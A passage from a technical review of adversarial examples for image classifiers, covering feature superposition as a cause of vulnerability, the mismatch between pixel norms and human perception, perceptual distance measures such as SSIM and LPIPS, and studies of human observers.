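The attacker has changed only feature 3. Feature 2 is still the strongest, so the correct answer is still 2, but the network's answer changes from 2 to 1. In three dimensions, with the features' directions all at right angles to each other, this attack would have no effect.

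The arrangement of the directions matters as well as how crowded they are. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, raising the third feature by 0.1 would lower the other two readouts by 0.05 each, so feature 2 would stay ahead and the attack would fail.

### Superposition in toy models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples, using toy models small enough for every feature to be known. Gorton and Lewis extended their experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. To control superposition, they varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them a network stored per dimension.

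Gorton and Lewis attacked each network with perturbations up to 10% of the length of an average input, and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped markedly at one point, where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This again suggests that the arrangement of features affects vulnerability.

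Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, so it might affect vulnerability in some other way. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened their result. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs while keeping feature frequency the same. The adversarially trained networks were more robust and had less superposition. In the example that Gorton and Lewis examined in detail, the average interference between features was about half that in the ordinary network.

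In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy task closer to classification. Each input lists the amount of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack, which nobody can do for a photograph. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer dimensions.

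They also derived the best perturbation for this network from the directions of its features. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker should change the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$$

In the three-feature example, moving the answer from 2 to 1 gives the proportions 1, −1 and 1.4, so the attacker should change the irrelevant third feature most. Projected gradient descent, which does not use the formula, found nearly the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random directions score 0.

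The formula depends only on the angles between features, so two networks with the same angles share the same best perturbations, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. This may explain why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tended to occur together in the training data. When the classes were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% transferred.

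These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues stress that the experiments do not show it is necessary, and Nakkiran's result on black and white pictures suggests that it is not. The network in that task had only one feature to store, and it was fragile because it had memorised wrong labels.

### Superposition in image networks

The evidence from real image networks is less direct, because nobody has a list of their features. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. They could compare more and less robust networks, but they could not change superposition directly and see whether robustness changed as a result.

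Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few of them at a time. They reasoned that more superposition makes this harder. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign that those networks had less superposition.

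They say they could think of no other change that would lower the autoencoders' error. But a robust network may discard some of the detail in a picture, which would make its activations vary less and so be easier to rebuild, however much the remaining features overlap.

A second test had mixed results. If attacks exploit interference, adversarial pictures should activate more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary pictures activated 126 dictionary features on average, and pictures attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. Pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack, activated only 128, which suggests that a large rise in active features may occur only with some attacks.

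Stevinson and colleagues worked with vision transformers, image networks based on the design behind most language models. They added a narrow layer just before the output, which forced the classes to overlap. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack that changed the classifier's answer from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. For instance, an attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class.

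Training can also make a wide layer act like a narrow one. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But in both experiments, some attacks still succeeded when interference between the classes predicted little about them. Those attacks must have exploited something else, possibly interference in earlier layers.

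### Why robust training reduces superposition

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two explanations. He used the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis and found that adversarially trained networks stored fewer features than ordinary ones. The features they dropped tended to interfere more with the others.

Elimadi then divided the 100 features into 30 strong ones, which he multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, which he multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones stood for non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 in every setting he tried, including two in which ordinary networks dropped none. He concludes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

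The result partly follows from the set-up. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, or about 1 or more. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm it, and a network had little to gain by keeping it. The toy model also reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, so its weak features predict no label. Elimadi acknowledges that his division only approximates the one Ilyas and colleagues made, and names tests on real networks as the next step.

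### Telling the explanations apart

One explanation attributes adversarial examples to faint but predictive patterns, and the other to a compact way of storing features. Each of these helps a network classify ordinary pictures. Both explanations also attribute transfer to the training data. They can both be true, as Elimadi assumes in proposing a chain of causes.

The two explanations differ on what a perturbation contains. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a perturbation towards "frog" adds real evidence for frogs, which is why a new network can learn from it. If superposition is the main cause, the perturbation may instead activate unrelated features that overlap with "frog" inside one network. Gorton and Lewis think this could still explain the relabelling experiment, since those features are useful in their own right. But a new network could then apply what it learned to real frogs only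 if its features were arranged similarly.

A good test would therefore be to compare two networks trained on the same pictures but with different arrangements of features. Perturbations should transfer between the networks if they contain real evidence for the target class, and mostly fail to transfer if they depend on overlaps. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, most failed to transfer. Image networks are harder to test this way because those trained from different random starts developed very similar overlaps between classes.

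A more direct test would use a network with enough room to give every feature its own direction, trained normally on ordinary pictures. If interference is the main cause of adversarial examples, this network should resist small perturbations. If non-robust features are the main cause, it should be about as vulnerable as networks without that room, because the faint patterns would still help it predict the label.

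## What imperceptible means and what pixel distance measures

Nearly all the attacks described so far keep the perturbation small in some norm, and their inventors usually call the result imperceptible. The word covers at least four different claims:

- **Indistinguishable**: an observer who sees both pictures cannot tell them apart.
- **Unsuspicious**: someone who sees only the altered picture does not suspect tampering.
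- **Label-preserving**: the correct answer is the same as before.
- **Natural**: the altered picture looks like an ordinary photograph or digit.

Looking natural and being unsuspicious are similar but different properties. A grainy photograph may look unnatural without making anyone suspect an attack, while a natural photograph of a stop sign covered in odd stickers may well raise suspicion. Each claim also needs its own test. An experimenter can ask people whether two pictures are the same, whether a picture has been tampered with, what it shows, or how realistic it looks.

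If the original is an ordinary picture, an indistinguishable change also meets the other three descriptions. The examples below show that the reverse does not hold. Their entries are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Change | Indistinguishable | Unsuspicious | Label-preserving | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value in a photograph changed by one brightness step | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
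| A whole photograph brightened by 8 steps | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every pixel of a digit changed by a quarter of the range | No | No | Yes | No |
| A handwritten 3 neatly redrawn as a 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Early papers switched, without saying so, between claiming that people couldn't see a change and claiming that it didn't alter the image's correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for the L-infinity norm on what anyone could distinguish, but they defended their MNIST budget of 0.25, which allows plainly visible changes, as label-preserving. Papernot and colleagues also required changes to be indistinguishable, but claimed that people could still classify their speckled digits.

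Many later papers chose a norm without discussing perception. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well, half used norms because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

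### The just noticeable difference

Psychologists call the smallest change that an observer can detect the just noticeable difference. This threshold varies between people and from one attempt to the next, so an experimenter has to report a median, or the size of change that a stated share of people notice. The threshold also depends on how people view the pictures.

Sen and colleagues measured when people first notice a perturbation, using three photographs common in this field, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants started from the original and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time. They stopped when they first noticed a difference, and could go back to the original as often as they liked. The experiment covered ten kinds of perturbation per picture, including one from the fast gradient sign method and one from projected gradient descent.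 Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

Half the participants had noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation of the panda by the time it changed each value by about 4 brightness steps. Participants had less time to look in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), where they saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other picture for a second. When an L-infinity attack had changed values by up to 4 steps, they called only 11% of pairs different. They also called 4% of identical pairs different, so some of that 11% was probably guesswork. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and attacks, but a perturbation that is invisible at a glance may be visible to someone who can look back and forth between the pictures.

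The display matters because it determines how large and bright a pixel appears. A 28-pixel digit is about 7 millimetres wide on a typical desktop monitor, and enlarging it four times makes a changed pixel much easier to see. None of Sen and colleagues' participants used phones, because the screens would have been too small.

Noise is also harder to see in finely textured parts of an image than on a blank background. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a perturbation that might go unnoticed in a photograph is easier to see on a sketch. A perturbation budget that suits photographs of fur and foliage may therefore be too large for digits, line drawings or a clear sky.

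### Pixel norms as a measure of visibility

The constraint $\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon$ does not exactly capture whether a change is visible, because some pictures within $\epsilon$ of the original look different from it and some pictures farther away look the same.

If a 32 by 32 colour picture consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 1,024 pixels change, the L2 distance is 55.4 and the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible values in all three norms. Yet a person comparing the two pictures side by side would have to look at the outermost stripe to tell them apart.

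Real pictures behave similarly, though less extremely. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly to fool a network. The altered pictures still look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed. The L2 distances were at least 15.8, nearly 50 times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. A defence that covers only small L2 distances offers no guarantee against such shifts and rotations.

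Two changes of the same size can also differ greatly in visibility. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps has almost the same L2 size as turning one black pixel white. The brightening is hard to notice without the original for comparison, while a white dot in a dark area stands out at once. The two changes have different L-infinity sizes, but the brightening has the same L-infinity size as any noise pattern that moves each value by 8 steps.

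These examples leave open whether some other norm, neither L2 nor L-infinity, would do better. Sen and colleagues found a way to test every norm at once. If a perturbation changes $s$ values by the same amount $a$, its size is

$$\|r\|_p = a \, s^{1/p}$$

Two perturbations that change the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. If one changes more values, it should become noticeable at the same $a$ as the other or at a smaller one. The table shows the medians for three pairs of perturbations.

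| Picture | Perturbation | Values changed | Median step at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values at random positions | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red values at random positions | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 random pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | A central square, 101 pixels a side | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

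All three pairs contradict the prediction. People look at eyes, so they notice changes there sooner. They are more sensitive to a change in all three colours of a pixel than to the same number of changes in red alone. For the square, Sen and colleagues suggest that its edge stood out against the black and white panda. A norm adds up the changes regardless of where they are or what surrounds them, so no choice of $p$ can explain any of these results.

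Equally noticeable changes differed by large factors when measured with the familiar norms. For the macaw image, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, the median L2 distance at which people noticed a change was about 4.1 for projected gradient descent and 17.3 when the experimenters reduced contrast by moving every value towards mid-grey by the same amount. An L2 limit of 10 would therefore allow an attack that most of these observers could see and exclude a loss of contrast that most could not.

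The L3 norm, which attack papers rarely use, came closest to a constant value at the point where people noticed the perturbation. Its values still varied a good deal, and the ranking comes from ten kinds of perturbation on three photographs, so the result is weak evidence for adopting L3. The evidence for rejecting all the norms is much stronger, because one clear counterexample is enough to reject a norm.

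### Pixel norms as a guarantee of the correct label

A norm could be a poor guide to visibility and still serve its purpose in the definition of an adversarial example, which is to ensure that the correct label stays the same. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) judges norms by how reliably an image's label also applies to the images that are nearby under each norm.

L2 does badly on MNIST by that standard. Goodfellow searched for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One pair was only 3.21 apart in L2. Adding or subtracting 0.25 at every pixel moves a digit by 7, more than twice as far, and leaves it readable. An L2 budget large enough to include the readable digit would also include a digit of another class. L0 and L1 had the same fault in his example, though he notes that they can do better in others.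 In L-infinity, the two digits were 0.996 apart, almost the maximum, while the noisy copy is only 0.25 from the original. This is a good reason to prefer L-infinity for MNIST, but the comparison covers only digits already in the dataset, and an attacker can draw new ones.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether someone could deliberately change the label people give a picture while keeping the altered picture a small distance from the original. They ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with a total of 399 participants. They asked separate groups of people what each picture showed, and inferred that two pictures must look different if the groups disagreed. They chose this over asking how similar two pictures were because pictures can be similar in many ways. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw adversarial examples made only to fool a network, and a third saw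 pictures at similarly small distances that the experimenters had designed to mislead people as well.

In the L0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels, roughly as many as the saliency-map attack changes, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. The budget therefore permits images that people would label differently. Sharif and colleagues stress that this does not mean earlier adversarial examples are visible or mislabelled. An attack that searches only for a network's mistake is not designed to turn a 3 into an 8.

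Sen and colleagues point out that asking people to label images detects only large differences, since people notice a change long before it makes them see a different object. They add that little can be learned about pictures of normal size from the thumbnails in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first criticism matters for studying what people can see, but asking people for the label is the right test of whether a budget preserves it.

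### Invariance attacks

If a budget contains pictures with a different correct label, then a network that never changes its answer within the budget must get those pictures wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into an attack. An invariance attack changes the correct answer and leaves the model's answer as it was:

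$$C(x') = C(x), \qquad C^*(x') \neq C^*(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon$$

The altered picture must also show something people can recognise, so erasing a digit does not count. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but networks trained to resist L0 changes still classify the image as a 3.

No gradient can guide this attack, because nobody can compute the gradient of human opinion. Tramèr and colleagues borrowed from existing digits instead:

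1. Take a test digit and collect the training digits of every other class.
2. Rotate and shift these slightly, which leaves their labels unchanged, and pick the one that comes closest to the test digit.
3. Move the test digit towards it, within the budget. For L0, divide the differing pixels into clusters and look for a small set of clusters that is enough to change the digit.

The researchers made 100 pictures this way for each budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

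| Budget | Label changed, automatic | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% | Not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is only slightly larger than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had argued would leave an image's correct label unchanged. Their argument holds for the noise-like perturbations their own attack produces, but not for every perturbation of that size.

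One result concerns a certified network, whose designers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly however anyone altered them, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On the 100 automatic pictures at that limit, the network gave the original digit's label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. Its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the handmade pictures. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right, and for many of these pictures it was not.

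Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones. When L0 changes to a picture led people to give it a new label, an undefended network gave that label 80% of the time, while networks built or trained to be robust gave it between 27% and 58% of the time. For L-infinity changes at 0.3, the figures were 33% for the undefended network and 0% for a network adversarially trained at that budget, but they come from only 21 digits, the ones whose label the automatic attack had changed. Still, the trend was consistent: the larger the budget Tramèr and colleagues used in adversarial training, the less often the network's label for these pictures matched the one people gave.

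Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. They are centred and straightened, and their pixels are nearly all black or white, so the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. A network can therefore rely on patterns that survive large perturbations but predict the label only in this dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than the undefended network.

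Choosing a better budget does not solve the problem. Suppose that a certain 3 is 2 units away from a picture that people read as a 5, and 7 units away from a noisy but readable 3. A network that is robust only up to a distance of 2 may still misclassify the noisy 3, while one that is robust up to 7 will classify the 5 as a 3. The conflict disappears only if the distance puts every picture with the same label closer than any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With that distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new picture correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

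The proof requires a distance to place any two pictures of cats, however different, closer together than any cat and any dog. A distance meant to measure visibility should not do this, because two photographs of different cats do look different. The result therefore rules out a simple distance that tracks the correct label everywhere, but not one that predicts which differences people can see.

The experiments used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, for example, a change with an L2 size of 19, and compared this with random noise of the same size. They describe the noise as imperceptible but report no test of that. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would amount to about 12 steps per value, which some people would probably see as grain. The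 comparison still works, because only the noise leaves a goldfinch in the picture. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a result by Sharif and colleagues that L-infinity changes of 25 steps reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Structural similarity, colour and visibility maps

Several older measures from image engineering take account of things that norms ignore. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two pictures through a small window that slides across both. In each window it multiplies three terms, for average brightness, contrast and structure:

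$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu\mu' + c_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma\sigma' + c_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xx'} + c_3}{\sigma\sigma' + c_3}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average values in the two windows, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ their covariance, which is high if the same places are bright in both. The small constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

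SSIM can separate the two changes that L2 could not. With a window of 7 by 7 pixels and the usual constants, brightening a mid-grey area by 8 steps gives a score of 0.998. A single white dot in a black area reduces the score to almost zero in the 49 windows that contain it, and to about 0.93 for a whole CIFAR-10 picture. But SSIM fails on the stripes, where people can hardly tell the two pictures apart. The shift swaps bright and dark everywhere, so the structure term and the whole score are both close to −1, which rates the pictures as near opposites.

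Sen and colleagues found that SSIM, which was designed to measure the loss of quality from compression, does not fit the just noticeable difference either. If it did, people would notice every kind of change to a picture at the same score, but the score varied with the kind of change. The earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution of pixel values into another, failed the same test. The version that Sen and colleagues used ignores where the values are in the picture, so the shifted stripes have a distance of zero. That is close to how they look, but any scrambled copy of a photograph would also have a distance of zero from the original.

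Colour-difference formulas address another weakness of pixel distance, which is that the distance between two sets of red, green and blue values is a poor guide to how different the colours look. Formulas such as CIEDE2000, an industry standard, convert the colours to a scale on which equal distances look roughly equal, then correct for the remaining unevenness. An attacker who uses one can make larger changes where people are less sensitive to colour. But these formulas compare single colours, usually pixel by pixel. They ignore texture, edges and whether a pixel is part of an eye, and they still measure a one-pixel shift of the image as a very large change.

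Visibility maps are designed to model the viewer as well as the picture. HDR-VDP-2, which Laidlaw and colleagues list among the available measures, simulates the optics of the eye and the early stages of vision. It uses the brightness of the display and the viewing distance to estimate how likely an observer is to detect a difference in each part of the picture. Among these measures, it comes closest to the definition of an indistinguishable change because it includes the viewing conditions. However, it requires those conditions to be known, and an attacker who posts a picture online does not know what screen people will view it on. Such a map also does not show whether a visible change alters the label.

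### Learned distances

The most common replacement for pixel norms today is a neural network. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, passes both pictures through a network trained to classify images and compares the activations inside it. At every position in every layer, it scales the list of activations to length 1, so that only their pattern counts. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, to stop large layers from dominating, and joins everything into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is the L2 distance between the two vectors:

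$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Layers of a convolutional network respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, so LPIPS can register a change in texture as one change rather than thousands of separate pixel changes. The original version also weights the activations to fit a set of human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the simpler version above.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS distance with people's answers in the one-second test, using about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet pictures. The pairs came from seven attacks, each at three budgets. These included L2 and L-infinity attacks, as well as attacks that warp the picture, recolour it or alter its JPEG compression. For each attack and budget, they took the average LPIPS distance and the share of pairs that people called different. The two had a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even a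 network with random weights did better than L2 distance.

A correlation of 0.94 is high, but it is between averages. It shows that LPIPS can rank attacks by their overall visibility, but not how well LPIPS predicts whether people will see the change in a particular picture. Averaging removes the differences between pictures, which were large enough to matter in the work of Sen and colleagues.

LPIPS also proved useful in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples within an LPIPS budget and tested it against five other kinds of attack. It classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity attacks. The researchers attribute the gain to LPIPS giving similar distances to similarly visible attacks, so one budget covers them all. An L2 or L-infinity budget large enough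 to cover every type would be too large for successful training.

A learned distance relies on the same kind of network that adversarial examples fool, so a nearly invisible change can make the distance far too large. Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet, which gave the best correlation, with such changes. Sen and colleagues measured the distance between activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 at the point where people first noticed a change to the macaw. The distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for projected gradient descent, although the two changes were equally noticeable by definition. The attack had been built to disturb that network. LPIPS may be less easily disturbed because it uses all the layers and scales them, but this experiment did not test LPIPS.

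An attacker will be more interested in the opposite error, a visible change that has a small distance. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks that search for a misclassified image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. With the limit set at 0.5 for both, people said the two images differed in 9% of the pairs from one attack and 27% of the pairs from the other. The attack with more visible changes was also much stronger, and reduced the accuracy of their best ImageNet network to 2.4%. Part of the gap in visibility may arise because the weaker attack did not use the whole distance allowed. But we would also expect a gap if a strong search finds images whose distance is too small for how visible the change is.

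In one version of the training method, the network being trained to classify images is also used to measure the distance between them. Training therefore changes the distance too, so a budget of 0.5 means something different at the end than at the beginning. The evaluation therefore used a fixed AlexNet to measure distance, which makes results comparable but gives every attacker the same known network to search for errors.

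## Experiments with human observers

The distance measures in the previous section all stand in for human judgement. Researchers have also tested people directly, to find out whether they can tell that a picture has been altered and whether the alteration influences what they think the picture shows. It can do so whether or not they notice it.

### Detecting changes within a pixel budget

For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) surveyed 330 people online. Each participant judged whether each of 50 bird images was perturbed. The images were ten photographs in five versions each, the original and four adversarial copies with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps out of 255. Before starting, participants saw an example of an 8-step perturbation, and then a 1-step example to warn them that some changes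 are hard to see.

Participants detected the perturbation in more than 80% of the pictures altered by 8 steps, and in a majority of those altered by 4. They did poorly at 2 steps and almost always missed changes of 1 step. Yet 1-step changes reduced the accuracy of two undefended bird classifiers, one from 73.7% to 0.15% and the other from 76.9% to 0.05%.

The participants missed nearly all the 1-step changes, so they cannot have answered "perturbed" for every picture. But each bird appeared five times, so they could compare a picture with another version they remembered. Someone who sees only one version would probably find the task harder.

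### Detecting recoloured and regenerated pictures

Unrestricted attacks do not limit the perturbation with a pixel norm. They may, for example, recolour a wall or use an image generator to redraw the picture. Their inventors have often called the results imperceptible, but without a norm, only people can confirm that. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on a total of 346 people. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

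Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The study collected 34,600 ratings in total. Participants saw the pictures one at a time, in a random selection that did not pair altered pictures with their originals. The study therefore measures whether altered pictures look suspicious on their own, not whether people can distinguish them from the originals.

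An ordinary significance test asks whether two averages differ. If it finds no difference, the pictures may look equally real, or the study may have had too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if there is good evidence that the averages are close:

$$-0.2 \leq \mu_{\text{authentic}} - \mu_{\text{altered}} \leq 0.2$$

They based the margin of 0.2 points on how much the average rating of authentic pictures varied when they simulated smaller groups of participants.

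| Attack | Method | Average rating, authentic | Average rating, altered | Difference | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
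| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |

All six attacks failed the test. Even for AdvPP, the most convincing, the difference was more than five times the margin. The attack that fooled the network most often, Natural Color Fool, was also the easiest for people to spot.

Some features of the study made detection easier. Participants read an explanation of common ways to modify pictures, and could continue only if they identified the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. More than 100 of the roughly 600 people invited failed this check, so the study probably favoured observant participants. The target network was also adversarially trained, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that the colour changes look less pronounced in the attacks' original papers.

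They also tested whether the pictures fooled four ordinary networks, and found almost no correlation between how convincing an attack was and how widely it transferred. They take this as a sign that their findings do not depend on the target network, but we cannot infer from it how visible the changes would be if the attacks had targeted an ordinary network from the start. The experiments are very strong evidence that people can spot these particular pictures, but weaker evidence against the inventors' claims about attacks on ordinary networks.

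### Why detection rates differ between experiments

Detection rates for changes of about 4 brightness steps vary widely. In the tests described in the previous section, the rate was about half when people could switch between the two pictures, and 11% when they saw each for one second. In the bird survey, the rate was more than half, although participants did not have the original beside them.

The pictures and attacks differed, but so did the tasks. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates an observer's ability to see a difference from their willingness to report one. If $H$ is the share of altered pictures that the observer calls altered and $F$ is the share of authentic pictures they call altered, their sensitivity is

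$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. An observer with a sensitivity of 1 might be cautious and flag only 2% of authentic pictures, in which case they would detect 16% of the altered ones. If the same observer became suspicious enough to flag 31% of authentic pictures, they would detect 69%. Their eyesight is the same in both cases. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms.

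Forewarning can make people more willing to report a change, and examples can also increase their sensitivity by teaching them what to look for. Requiring participants to say which of two side-by-side pictures was altered removes much of the effect of caution. The observer in the example would be right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice they would probably do better, because the original shows them which details belong to the scene. With a single picture, they have to decide whether grain comes from an attack or from the camera.

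How people rate a picture also depends on the other pictures in the test. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, authentic photographs received average ratings of 0.92 to 1.03 when mixed with pictures from four of the attacks, but only 0.59 and 0.72 when mixed with those from AdvPP and ACA. Participants who saw the AdvPP or ACA pictures also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. They seem to have grown suspicious of every picture because the altered ones were harder to spot.

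Participants in all these experiments knew they were looking for changes. People who have no reason to suspect an attack would probably notice fewer.

### Guessing the machine's label

Some experiments test whether people's answers shift towards the label the attacker wants. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine would label pictures, including patterns resembling television static, collages of features, altered digits, natural photographs and 3D objects. People's guesses reliably matched the machine's labels across all these types, which the researchers took as evidence that people and machines can associate similar features with a label.

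People can agree with the machine's label in this way without seeing the object it names. Someone shown a pattern of yellow and black stripes and asked to choose between "school bus" and "violin" can pick the bus by colour alone. Colour would help much less if the choices were "school bus" and "bee".

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that such educated guesses explain most of the agreement. They found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between participants and pictures. In five experiments, they varied the pictures, the available answers, the attack and the data used to train the network. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell nearly to chance. Even when several networks confidently gave a picture the same label, people seldom chose it, especially if the other answers also matched superficial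 features of the picture.

The dispute is partly about what participants were asked. People can predict a machine's mistake well without being inclined to make it themselves. Many of the pictures were also visibly strange, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether small perturbations of ordinary photographs affect people.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs under an L-infinity limit of 32 steps per pixel value, an eighth of the full range. They chose a perturbation that people could see but that would not change the label someone gave with unlimited time. They relied on transfer from networks to people, attacking ten networks at once after adding a layer to each that blurred the outer parts of the picture as the eye does.

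The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen. A picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns that cut short further visual processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". In the main test, one label was correct and the perturbation pushed networks towards the other.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the object. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

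People also made more mistakes with the upright version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed these data and estimated that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is the average difference divided by a measure of how much the results vary between people. It was 0.66, where psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

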